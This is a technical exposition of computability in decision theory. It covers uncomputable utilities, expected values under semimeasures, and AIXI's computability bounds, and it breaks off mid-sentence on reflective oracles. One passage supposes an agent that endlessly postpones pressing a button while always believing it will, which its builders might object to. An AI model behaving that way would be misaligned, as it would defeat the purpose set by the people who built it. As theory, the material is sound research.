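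Letting both agents compute for longer does not solve the problem. For any fixed data, their predictions approach those of their ideal priors as computing time grows, and the ideal priors' predictions agree after enough data. But the agents have to predict at some point, and the construction works against any computable schedule for how long they compute, however generous.

Restricting which approximations count as acceptable can make them all agree in the long run, for example if everyone has to use the same machine and the same schedule. But any predictor that learned to predict z would disagree with the first agent, so a group that includes the first agent has to exclude every such predictor. The restriction therefore amounts to assuming that the data will not look like z, and the people who wanted universal agreement hoped to avoid assumptions of this kind.

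Subjective Bayesians can accept lasting disagreement between approximations more easily, because they think rationality does not single out one prior. For them, the choice of machine is another personal choice, but then Solomonoff's prior no longer has a special claim to objectivity.

Others, like Solomonoff, treat M as a "gold standard" that actual predictors should approach even if they never match it. An unreachable ideal can still guide people, and more computing time does improve the approximation for any fixed data in the long run. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and limits on its computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of that machine's prior. Aiming to approximate a Solomonoff prior therefore rules out no computable predictor unless someone also argues for a particular machine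 or way of approximating it. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to examine which patterns a given predictor assumes, since every computable predictor must assume some.

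## Utilities that cannot be computed

The examples so far gave each outcome a utility that was easy to state, such as 1 for a prize and 0 for no prize. The difficulty was in the probabilities, or in finding out which programs halt. But an agent may also care about something that no program could score, however much of the future it was given as input.

### What a program can learn from an endless history

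A history is an endless sequence of symbols, each recording what happens at one time step. A utility function U assigns a real number to every history. U is computable if a single program, given any n and reading the symbols of any history h one by one, halts and outputs a fraction within 2^-n of U(h). *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses essentially this definition. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses an equivalent one, in which a program reads a finite beginning of h and outputs a lower and an upper bound on the utility of every history that begins this way. Both bounds must converge to U(h) as the beginning gets longer.

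For example, suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the reward at step t has weight 2^-t. All rewards after step n add at most 2^-n in total, so a program can stop reading after step n and compute the sum to within 2^-n.

Every computable utility function U is continuous, which means that for any desired precision, some finite beginning of a history h determines U(h) to that precision. Given any n, a program that computes U outputs a fraction within 2^-n of U(h) after finitely many steps, so it reads no further than the first k symbols of h, for some k. It outputs the same fraction for any other history with the same first k symbols. Both utilities are within 2^-n of that fraction, so they differ by at most twice 2^-n.

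If there are only finitely many different symbols, one k is enough for all histories. Otherwise, there would be arbitrarily long beginnings after which the program still has to read more. We could then build a history symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol so that infinitely many of these beginnings start with the symbols chosen so far, and the program would never stop reading it. A computable utility on such histories is therefore bounded, because the program gives only finitely many different answers at any one precision. In the St. Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^t if that happens on toss t. This payoff is not computable, because it could still be arbitrarily large after any number of tails.

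### The button

Suppose an agent has a button, and each day's symbol is 1 if the agent presses the button that day and 0 if it does not. A history has utility 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise.

No program computes this utility. If one did, we could run it on the history 000... to get the utility to within 1/4. It would read some finite number k of zeros and output a fraction no larger than 1/4. It would output the same fraction for the history with k zeros followed by a 1, even though the utility of that history is 1.

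A program can still approach the utility from below by printing 0 until it reads a 1, and printing 1 from then on. This resembles the halting problem, with a button press in place of a halt, but the obstacle is more basic. A machine with a halting oracle can compute α, the total weight of the programs that halt, but it can't compute the utility of the button, because it has read only finitely many days when it answers. The oracle helps only if the machine receives a program that generates the history, since the oracle can then determine whether that program ever prints a 1. Demski notes that an ordinary program can't always tell whether the button will ever be pressed, even if the history includes the agent's own source code.

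We could make this utility computable by adding a symbol to the front of each history, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. The utility is then the front symbol. Demski answered a suggestion of this kind by pointing out that the new format contains sequences that describe no possible history, such as a 1 followed only by zeros. An agent also never observes the front symbol, only what happens on each day. It would have to estimate the probability that the symbol is 1 to decide what to do, so the difficulty moves from the utility to the probability.

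### Utilities with no best policy

A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible past. For the button, there is a best policy despite the discontinuity, which is to press it at once. Other discontinuous utilities leave the agent with no best policy at all. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that first acts at step t gets a reward of 1 − 1/t, and an agent that never acts gets nothing. Whatever step the agent plans to act at, one step later would be better. The table also shows what happens if we multiply the reward by 0.9^t, a discount of 10% per step:

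| First action at step | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

Without the discount, an agent that compares acting now with acting one step later always waits, so it gets the worst possible result. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can avoid this by acting at step 100, since no policy earns 1 or more. With the discount, acting very late is worth almost the same as never acting, so the utility is continuous, and acting at step 4 is best.

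Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists whenever the utility is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations. In any sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible, infinitely many choose the same first action, infinitely many of those respond in the same way to what comes next, and so on. The policy that makes all these shared choices agrees, for any number of steps, with policies of nearly the highest value, so by continuity its own value is the highest. Continuity fails in the undiscounted example. The policies that act at steps 2, 3, 4 and so on have values that approach 1, but their shared choice at every step is to wait, and the policy that always waits earns 0.

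If the utility and the environment's probabilities are also computable, a program can find an ε-optimal policy. It finds a number of steps after which nothing can change the utility by more than a small fraction of ε, then compares the finitely many policies for those steps.

### Expected values without a utility of complete worlds

Demski argues that an uncomputable utility function need not be a problem for an agent. He describes a common picture of rational preference in which utility is a computable function of worlds, where a world is a complete physical description of the universe. Computability seems a natural assumption because the agent has to use the function somehow. But an agent never considers a complete world. It considers propositions, such as "I press the button today", and needs only their probabilities and expected utilities.

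Demski takes the alternative from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, whose theory assigns a probability P and an expected utility U directly to propositions. The theory doesn't assume that there are complete worlds behind them. It does require the numbers to fit together when we split a proposition E into the cases where A is true and where A is false:

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

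In Demski's example, an agent starts with probability 2^-(t+1) that it will press the button on day t, and probability 1/2 that it never will. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 2^-(n+1), against 1/2 for no press ever. So the expected utility is

2^-(n+1) / (2^-(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(2^n + 1).

This is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten. These values are consistent with one another. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 1, which is worth 1, and a 3/4 chance of no press that day, which leaves an expected utility of 1/3, so the average is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Pressing today is always worth 1, so the agent presses at once. It has computed every number it needed, although no program computes the utility of a complete history.

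Demski later wrote that he had made the view he criticized more extreme than necessary to make several points at once. One was that an uncomputable utility looks strange if we start from worlds, but much less strange if we start from expected values and then ask what function of worlds would justify them.

### A button that a random program presses

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Demski with a different distribution over the same histories. Coin tosses choose a program for a prefix-free universal machine, as in the definition of Ω. On round n, the button goes down if the program halts after exactly n steps, and otherwise nothing happens. Anyone can generate the first n rounds quickly by tossing coins and running the program for n steps. The probability of any finite initial part of a history is also computable, because the machine can read at most n bits of its program in n steps. But the probability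 that the button ever goes down is Ω, so the expected utility is uncomputable, as Kosoy points out.

Waiting does not solve the problem. If the button has not been pressed after n rounds, the probability that it ever will be is (Ω − Ω_n)/(1 − Ω_n), where Ω_n is the probability that the program halts within n steps. In the earlier example with five halting programs, Ω was 17/32 and Ω_9 was 14/32. The probability of a press is therefore 17/32 at the start and (3/32)/(18/32) = 1/6 after nine rounds without one. An agent can compute the 14/32 and the 18/32 by running programs, but to compute the 3/32 it has to know which of the remaining programs will halt.

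The two examples differ in how well the agent can bound the probability of a late press. For any computable distribution over histories, let r_n be the probability of a press within the first n days. A program can compute r_n for every n, and r_n rises to the expected utility of the button, so this expected utility is left-computable. By the lemma on increasing sequences, the expected utility is computable if and only if r_n converges at a computable rate. In Demski's example, r_n is 1/2 − 2^-(n+1), which is within 2^-(n+1) of its limit, so the rate is computable. In Kosoy's example, r_n is Ω_n, and no program can compute the rate.

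Every left-computable number from 0 to 1 can be an expected utility in this way. If the running total for α rises from q_(n−1) to q_n at stage n, let the probability of a press on day n be q_n − q_(n−1). The expected utility is then α, and an agent choosing between this gamble and a sure 0.7 faces the same problem as with the ticket worth α.

So Demski's approach can make an uncomputable utility harmless, but only if the agent's beliefs are suitable. Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility has computable expected values for all the propositions that matter, and one favourable example is not enough to tell. She adds that Demski does not specify the language of the propositions or how observations should change their values.

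Demski's preferred version of the theory uses logical induction, which revises its estimates every day and only has to avoid giving efficient traders unlimited profits. He acknowledges that this does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions such as whether a program halts. An agent that benefits from waiting could therefore put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. Demski says that these beliefs are coherent, but that the people who built the system might strongly object to its behaviour.

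### Whether anyone needs such utilities

Kosoy doubts that a theory of rational agents should cover uncomputable utilities at this stage. She distrusts generalisation for its own sake and thinks researchers should first understand the simplest interesting case, computable utilities. She thinks they are still far from understanding it. In her discussion with Demski, she also called discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated, partly because an agent that has them may have no best policy.

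Demski answered that he wanted to allow for every preference a rational agent could have, so the theory would not rule out some human preferences in advance. Where there is no best policy, he would settle for a bound on the agent's loss. He also suggested that people may keep refining their values forever through philosophical reflection. If so, there may never be a finished list of what they value from which a program could compute a utility.

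Some ordinary wishes have the form of the button. Someone may want humanity never to die out, or want a proof of some conjecture to be found, however long it takes. No finite stretch of history can show that humanity will last forever or that the proof will never come. But a person who discounts the future even slightly, so that a proof in a million years is worth almost nothing, has a continuous utility. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people really care about the indefinite future without discounting it.

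### Utilities of programs

Suppose an agent outside a universe decides which program the universe will run. The agent may have a simple utility for each possible result, such as a table that assigns a number to every output and to never halting. Its utility for programs can still be uncomputable, because computing it also requires knowing which result each program produces.

Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. Similar reasoning shows that if a computable utility V of programs depends only on their output, including whether they ever halt, then V must be constant. Suppose V is not constant. Let e be an endless loop that prints nothing, and let a be a program whose utility differs from that of e. For any program p, write a new program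 that runs p without printing anything and then, if p halts, does what a does. The new program has the utility of a if p halts and the utility of e if it does not. A good enough approximation of V would distinguish the two cases and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem does not cover utilities that also depend on how long a program takes. For example, suppose the utility is 2^-t if a program halts after t steps and 0 if it never halts. This utility is computable, because we can find it to within 2^-n by running the program for n steps.

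Even when V is uncomputable, an agent can approach it by trial and error. The agent assigns p the utility of never halting while p runs, and switches to the utility of p's output if p halts. A logical inductor can give better estimates while p is still running, because it learns to give similar estimates to programs that provably have the same output. But for a program that never halts, its estimates may converge to a wrong value if the axioms do not settle whether the program halts.

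One can object that "never halts" should not count as a result that an agent could value directly, since nobody ever observes it. On this view, running a program yields partial information that grows over time, and utility should depend continuously on that information. A defender can reply that valuing a result is usually easier than bringing it about. In Go, anyone who knows the rules can check who won a finished game, but finding a winning move in an unfinished one is much harder. Similarly, the agent in the example knows exactly how much it likes every result but cannot compute which program leads to which result.

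### Computing a utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences between gambles. It assumes three things:

- For any two gambles P and Q, the agent finds one at least as good as the other, and its preferences are transitive.
- If Q is at least as good as P, this stays true when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- If Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is at most as good as Q, and another is at least as good.

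Under these axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The theorem does not show that any program can compute u. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, asks when a program can. The question matters for a theory of agents that can only run programs, and for a scientist who wants to predict someone's choices by working out that person's utilities.

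The outcomes may form a continuum, such as the real numbers, as long as a program can list simple outcomes that come arbitrarily close to every outcome and can compute the distances between them. For the real numbers, the simple outcomes can be the fractions. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a fraction as its probability. Lopez-Wild strengthens the first axiom by requiring the preferences to be "computable continuous". This means that small changes to a gamble must not reverse a strict preference. Also, for any simple gamble, a program must be able to confirm that another gamble is strictly better or strictly worse whenever this is true, though it need not detect indifference.

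Lopez-Wild proves that a computable utility function then represents the preferences. Any other computable utility that represents them differs only in its unit and zero point, both of which are computable. In the proof, Lopez-Wild also shows how to obtain the utility from the preferences alone.

We can approximate the utility of an outcome x that lies between two simple gambles R and S. We set the utility of R to 0 and that of S to 1, then compare x with two mixtures of R and S, one that gives S with probability 1/3 and one that gives S with probability 2/3. We run two searches in parallel, one for a confirmation that x is better than the first mixture and one for a confirmation that x is worse than the second. At least one of these is true, so a search succeeds, and the possible values shrink to an interval 2/3 as long. After twelve such rounds, the interval is shorter than 0.01. If we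 compared x with a single mixture, the search could run forever when the agent is indifferent between them. The overlapping intervals avoid this, as they did in Turing's number system.

The preferences about the button violate the strengthened axiom, so the theorem does not apply to them. Never pressing the button is strictly worse than pressing it today. But a history in which the button is pressed on day one million is exactly as good as pressing it today, and is very close to a history in which it is never pressed. A small change can therefore remove a strict preference.

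It also excludes unbounded utilities. Suppose that for every n there is an outcome worth at least n more than x. A gamble that yields this outcome with probability 1/n, and x otherwise, is worth at least 1 more than x. As n grows, the gamble becomes almost the same as getting x for certain, but it is still worth at least 1 more.

Lopez-Wild proves only a partial converse. If the outcomes form a computably compact space, such as a closed interval, then every computable utility produces preferences that satisfy his axioms. Compactness gives a computable bound on the utility, which a program can use to compute expected values. Whether the converse holds without compactness is an open question.

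His theorem uses classical logic, in which the agent has a definite preference between any two gambles even if no program can find it. Constructive mathematics does not allow this assumption. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) studies gambles that can vary as mathematical knowledge grows. For example, a conjecture may be open at one stage, then turn out true in one possible future and false in another. In this setting, preferences can satisfy constructive versions of the three axioms and still have no expected utility representation.

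### Expected utility when a history may stop

Even if a utility function is continuous, its expected value can be uncomputable when the agent's beliefs are uncomputable. For example, the beliefs might form a left-computable semimeasure like Solomonoff's prior, in which the continuations of a history may have less total probability than the history itself. The agent then has to choose what utility to assign to the missing probability.

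Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They use the Choquet integral, which for a utility u that is never negative is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure ν gives to histories with utility at least b. This amounts to assuming the worst. If a history stops, the agent counts it as having the lowest utility that any continuation could have.

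Suppose a history has utility 1 if it begins with 1 and utility 0.4 if it begins with 0. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a 1 and 1/4 to a 0, so the remaining 1/4 is missing. The Choquet integral assigns the missing 1/4 a utility of 0.4, so the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would give 0.8 instead.

The Choquet value rises from 0.7 to 0.85 if further computation shows that the missing part belongs to histories that begin with 1, and stays at 0.7 if it belongs to histories that begin with 0. It can never fall, because it already assigns the missing part the utility of the worst continuation. The rescaled value would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the second case.

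Wyeth and Hutter's theorem generalises this. If u is continuous, left-computable and never negative, and the agent's policy and its environment together produce a left-computable semimeasure over histories, then the Choquet expected utility is left-computable. If the environment is left-computable, so is the highest value any policy can achieve. A program can approach this value by running the approximations for different policies in parallel and keeping the largest result so far.

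The theorem can fail if we read the missing probability as the agent's death and count only the rewards it received before dying. Suppose the next reward is −1, and death would prevent it. Until a program prints that step, the estimate treats the missing probability as death, with a value of 0. If the program then prints the step, the estimate falls. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings agree, because the rewards in the worst continuation are then all zeros.

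The choice between them can change which policy looks better. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^-t, and the lowest possible reward is 1. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. But if the agent assumes the worst continuation, it counts a reward of 1 at every step after the history stops, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and looks better.

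The theorem does not directly improve Leike and Hutter's result on ε-optimal choices, which only needed limit-computable values.

### When there is no number to approach

All these expected utilities exist, even if no program can compute them. If the utility is unbounded, its expected value may not exist. De Blanc (2007) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* for an agent that gives an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. His 2009 paper extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment forever.

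De Blanc assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on this probability from the environment's description. Solomonoff's prior has this property. He also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives and is "computably unbounded", meaning that, given any number m, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m. The St. Petersburg payoff satisfies this condition although it is not computable on every history. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility is computably unbounded below as well as above, the expected utility is always undefined.

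The proof relies on the same fast growth as the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on input 0. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each program that outputs a number m, there is an environment that runs the program, finds perceptions that guarantee a utility above m, and shows them to the agent whatever the agent does. We can compute a lower bound on this environment's probability, so we can also compute, as a function of n, a utility large enough to make utility times probability at least 1. B(n) exceeds this function infinitely often. The sum for the expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot converge.

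There are 28^12, or about 2.3 × 10^17, six-state Turing machines. If an agent divides a probability of 1/64 equally among them, each gets about 7 × 10^-20. But the busy beaver value S(6) is so large that an environment that yields S(6) units of utility still dominates the expected utility sum. If the prior shrinks faster, but still at a computable rate, the same problem appears at a larger number of states.

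More computation does not help such an agent. If the utility is bounded below, the running total grows past every bound, unlike the running total for α. If every policy has an infinite expected utility, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. If the utility is unbounded in both directions, the estimates have no value to converge to.

De Blanc considers a bounded utility the simplest remedy, because its expected value always exists. An agent could also consider fewer environments. Or it could care about something other than its perceptions, and then whether the expected value exists would depend on the particular utility.

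An uncomputable utility can also avoid the problem. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite for any policy. Suppose the i-th environment on a list has a probability proportional to 2^-i and the agent follows a computable policy. A program can then reproduce the agent's perceptions from i, so their complexity grows only about as fast as the number of digits in i, and the weighted sum converges. The theorem does not apply because no program can find, for every m, perceptions whose complexity is guaranteed to exceed m. Such a program could produce the perceptions from m alone, and a large m can be written in far fewer than m bits, so their complexity would be less than m.

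## Agents whose choices converge to an uncomputable ideal

An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior predicts a sequence of bits but does not influence it. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the method to an idealised agent called AIXI, whose actions affect what it observes and how much reward it gets.

### What AIXI maximises

At each step, AIXI chooses one of finitely many actions and receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The reward at step t has weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy after a given history is the expected weighted sum of future rewards, divided by the total weight of the remaining steps, so a reward of 1 at every remaining step gives a value of 1.

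AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It considers every environment that, given the agent's actions, is a left-computable semimeasure over percepts. Each environment ν gets a weight w(ν) proportional to 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The weighted average is the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions).

AIXI is any policy that has the highest possible value under ξ after every history. Each universal machine gives its own ξ and therefore its own AIXI.

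For example, suppose that only two environments are still possible. In both, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 0 in the first environment, which has probability 0.9, and always gives 1 in the second. AIXI discounts rewards by 10% per step. Pulling A forever is worth 0.5. Pulling B once reveals the environment, so AIXI can then stay with B if the reward is 1 and switch to A if it is 0. This plan is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, so AIXI tries B. With a discount of 20% per step, the plan is worth only 0.46, so AIXI never tries B and never learns what reward it gives.

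### An environment that rewards departures

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program computed AIXI's choices. We could then write an environment that does the following at each step:

1. Run the program on the history to find out which action AIXI would take.
2. If the agent has taken AIXI's action at every step so far, give it a reward of 0.
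3. If the agent has ever taken a different action, give it a reward of 1.

This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. If AIXI acts in it, every reward is 0. The mixture learns to predict the consequences of the actions AIXI actually takes, as Solomonoff's prior does for sequences. The value AIXI expects from its own policy therefore tends to 0.

But the environment gave every percept so far probability 1, so its own probability never falls below w. A single departure would earn a reward of 1 forever in this environment, so departing always has value at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from its own policy, departing is better, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI maximises value.

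This is Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors, with rewards in place of predictions. It rules out only exact maximisation. If w is 2^-20, departing may be worth only about a millionth, so an agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 could ignore it.

### Histories that stop

AIXI could fail to be limit-computable for two reasons. One is that it must choose an exactly optimal action, which can be one level harder than approximating the values because actions may tie. The other is Hutter's original definition of a policy's value.

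That definition is iterative. It adds up the rewards of the first m steps, weights each sum by the probability that the history gets as far as step m, and lets m grow. If a history stops, all its rewards drop out of the calculation, including those the agent has already received.

Leike and Hutter show that an agent that maximises iterative value can fail to maximise its expected reward. Suppose action 1 pays 1 and the environment then stops, while action 2 pays 0.01 and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The iterative value of action 1 is 0, because no history that begins with it reaches step 2. The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 0.01 instead of 1.

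The iterative value is also harder to approximate. As m grows, the sum can rise because of new rewards and fall because more histories have stopped. For each m, a program can approach the sum from below, but getting from these sums to the value requires a second limit.

Suppose an environment runs a program f on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. It gives a reward of 1 each time f halts, and stops if f runs forever on some input. Its iterative value is 1 if f halts on every input and 0 otherwise. An agent choosing between this environment and a guaranteed value of 1/2 must therefore decide whether f halts on every input, even if it accepts a loss of 0.1. No trial-and-error procedure can decide this for every f.

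Leike and Hutter recommend a recursive definition instead, in which the value after a history h and an action a is

V(h, a) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_e ν(e | h, a) × (γ_t r + Γ_(t+1) V(h, a, e)).

Here e is the next percept, r is the reward in it, Γ_t is the total weight of the steps from t on, and V(h, a, e) is the value after that percept. The recursive value counts every reward the agent receives, even if the history stops later. With a discount of 10% per step, if f halts on the first ten inputs but not on the eleventh, the environment's recursive value is about 0.65, whereas its iterative value is 0.

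### A limit-computable agent

The highest recursive value an agent can get after taking action a is a quotient N(a)/D. The denominator D is the probability of the percepts so far, given the actions, times the total weight of the remaining steps. The numerator N(a) is the sum of the weighted future rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the whole history up to that reward, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible later. Both are left-computable, because rewards are never negative and looking further ahead can only add to the sum. The value is therefore limit-computable, and so is an ε-optimal choice.

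All actions share the same denominator, so the agent only needs to compare numerators. It can do so as follows:

1. Run the programs for the environments until they give a positive lower bound d on D.
2. Keep improving the lower bounds on N(a) for all actions.
3. Switch to another action when its lower bound exceeds that of the current action by more than ε × d.

This applies the earlier switching rule to the numerators. The final choice has a numerator at most ε × d below the highest, so after division by D, which is at least d, the loss is at most ε. Losses at successive steps can add up, but the agent can keep the total within ε by allowing a loss of at most ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on.

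As with other left-computable values, the number of switches has a computable bound. If the discount weights of all steps add up to 1, the agent switches fewer than 1/(ε × d) times. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and d = 1/1000, it switches fewer than 10,000 times before it settles on an action for that history.

An agent can compute an ε-optimal choice if it knows its environment and that environment is computable and never stops. With a discount of 10% per step and ε = 0.01, the agent only has to look 44 steps ahead, because all later steps together have less than 1% of the total weight.

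### How far the bounds reach

Leike and Hutter give upper and lower bounds on how hard each version of the agent is to compute. An upper bound of Δ2 means that some optimal policy of that kind is limit-computable, and each higher level allows one more nested limit. A policy is Σ1-hard if someone who knew its choices could decide whether any given program halts, and Π2-hard if they could decide whether any given program halts on every input. Someone who knew the choices of a Σ3-hard policy could decide questions one level higher.

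| Agent | Rewards that count | Exact choice | ε-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | all | Δ2 | computable |
| Knows its environment, which may stop | all received | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | all received | Δ3, Σ1-hard (gap) | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Knows its environment, which may stop | only in endless histories | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI | only in endless histories | Δ4, Π2-hard (gap) | Δ3, Π2-hard |

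These lower bounds hold for particular environments or universal machines. Except in the two entries marked as gaps, each bound rules out the level just below the upper bound. For instance, a Σ1-hard policy cannot be computable, so Δ2 is the best possible level for an ε-optimal AIXI on such a machine.

For exact AIXI with the recursive value, the lower bound rules out a computable policy but not a limit-computable one. Exact AIXI would be limit-computable if two or more actions tied for best after only finitely many histories. A program could then store the choices for those histories, and after any other history the action with the highest estimated value would eventually be the best one. Leike and Hutter list as open questions whether the iterative version has infinitely many ties for some universal mixture, and whether it has only finitely many for some other one.

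Leike and Hutter's journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), made the recursive value the standard definition and corrected two problems that other researchers had found, one in the definition of an environment and one in a proof about the iterative value. The bounds in the table did not change. The 2015 abstract claimed "corresponding" lower bounds, while the published abstract (2018) claims them only "in most cases". The published abstract still states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorems prove this for the iterative value on a suitable machine, not for the recursive value that Leike and Hutter recommend.

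### When every ε-optimal policy decides halting

The proof that no AIXI is computable does not rule out computable ε-optimal versions. Leike and Hutter prove that, for one universal machine, no ε-optimal version is computable when ε = 1/9.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent has observed a run of ones followed by a zero. If the zero comes at step n, the agent's action at that step then determines everything that follows:

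- Action 1 pays 1/2 at every later step.
- Action 2 pays 1 at every later step if program p_n halts. If p_n runs forever, the environment stops and pays nothing more.

A program can approximate ν from below, because it can run p_n and, if p_n halts, add the probability of the rewards for action 2. The new mixture, ξ' = ν/2 + ξ/8, is also universal, since it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight.

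Up to the zero, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so the agent learns nothing about which is right. If p_n halts, action 2 is better by 1/2 in ν, which contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the difference in value. The ξ part could favour action 1 by at most 1/8, so action 2 is ahead by at least 1/8. If p_n never halts, action 1 is ahead by at least 1/8, by the same calculation. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 only increases these differences.

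The wrong action thus loses at least 1/8, which is more than a 1/9-optimal policy can lose, so every such policy must take action 2 exactly when p_n halts. Anyone who could compute such a policy's choices could solve the halting problem.

The result depends on requiring a good choice after every history, however unlikely. If the policy only had to be ε-optimal at the start, a finite table of actions would be enough, because discounting makes all steps after some step m together worth less than ε, and there are only finitely many histories of up to m steps. Some program contains that table, just as some program contains the first n digits of any real number.

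The construction also puts most of the weight on an environment designed to be difficult. It remains unproven that ε-optimal policies decide halting on every universal machine. But for this machine, an agent that runs the approximation for a computable number of stages before each action follows a computable policy, so it loses more than 1/9 after infinitely many histories.

### An agent that keeps exploring

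Even an agent with AIXI's exact policy may perform poorly in its actual environment. As in the example with the levers, it may never try an action that would have earned a high reward, because under its prior the expected loss from trying it is too large. Leike shows in his thesis that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more than AIXI does. At each step t, it calculates how much it could expect to learn about its environment by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold ε_t, it explores for a while, and otherwise it takes AIXI's action for one step. The thresholds shrink to 0 slowly enough that the fraction of time the agent spends exploring also tends to 0. In every computable environment, the average difference over time between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy tends to 0.

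BayesExp relies on exact maximisation, so Leike and Hutter do not expect it to be limit-computable. They replace its exact choices with increasingly accurate ε-optimal ones and obtain a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee. This works for geometric discounting, which reduces the weight of rewards by the same percentage at each step, but not for some slower forms of discounting.

### Agents that model their equals

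AIXI can only learn to predict environments that its prior includes, and its prior includes only left-computable ones. Suppose two AIXI agents play a game that never ends and see each other's actions. The first agent's environment then includes the second agent, whose choices no program computes, so that environment is not computable. Every left-computable probability measure is computable, so the first agent's prior excludes this environment, and the first agent is not guaranteed to ever predict the second.

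Giving both agents a halting oracle and a prior over all environments that can use it does not help. Such an environment could simulate any agent computable with the oracle, so by the earlier proof the best agent would again be outside the class.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The "grain of truth" problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

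Their example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some step, then defects. It also defects forever once the other player has defected. A player who expects the opponent to defect first at step 10 does best to defect at step 9. That strategy is also in the class, so the class contains a grain of truth, but the class is very small.

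The class of all computable strategies is too small in a different way. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player has a prior over all computable strategies and a program computes its best response. The second player can run this program and show the other side every time. This strategy is computable, so the first player gives it positive probability and comes to expect its own choices to lose. It would do better to choose differently, so the program does not compute a best response.

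### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, on input x, print the output a with probability above p?" T may flip coins and may consult the same oracle, even about T itself. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. If T might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

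A halting oracle could not answer such questions about programs that consult it, because a program could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. An oracle that can answer some questions at random avoids this contradiction. Suppose T asks whether it prints *a* with probability above 1/2, then prints *b* if the answer is yes and *a* if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, T would never print *a*, and if it always answered no, T would always print *a*, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T prints *a* with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

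Players can use the oracle to predict each other without running simulations. To find the probability that an opponent shows heads, a player asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on.

The oracle also settles ties. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a player who can approximate the values V(a) and V(b) of two actions to any precision. The player writes a program that prints a with probability

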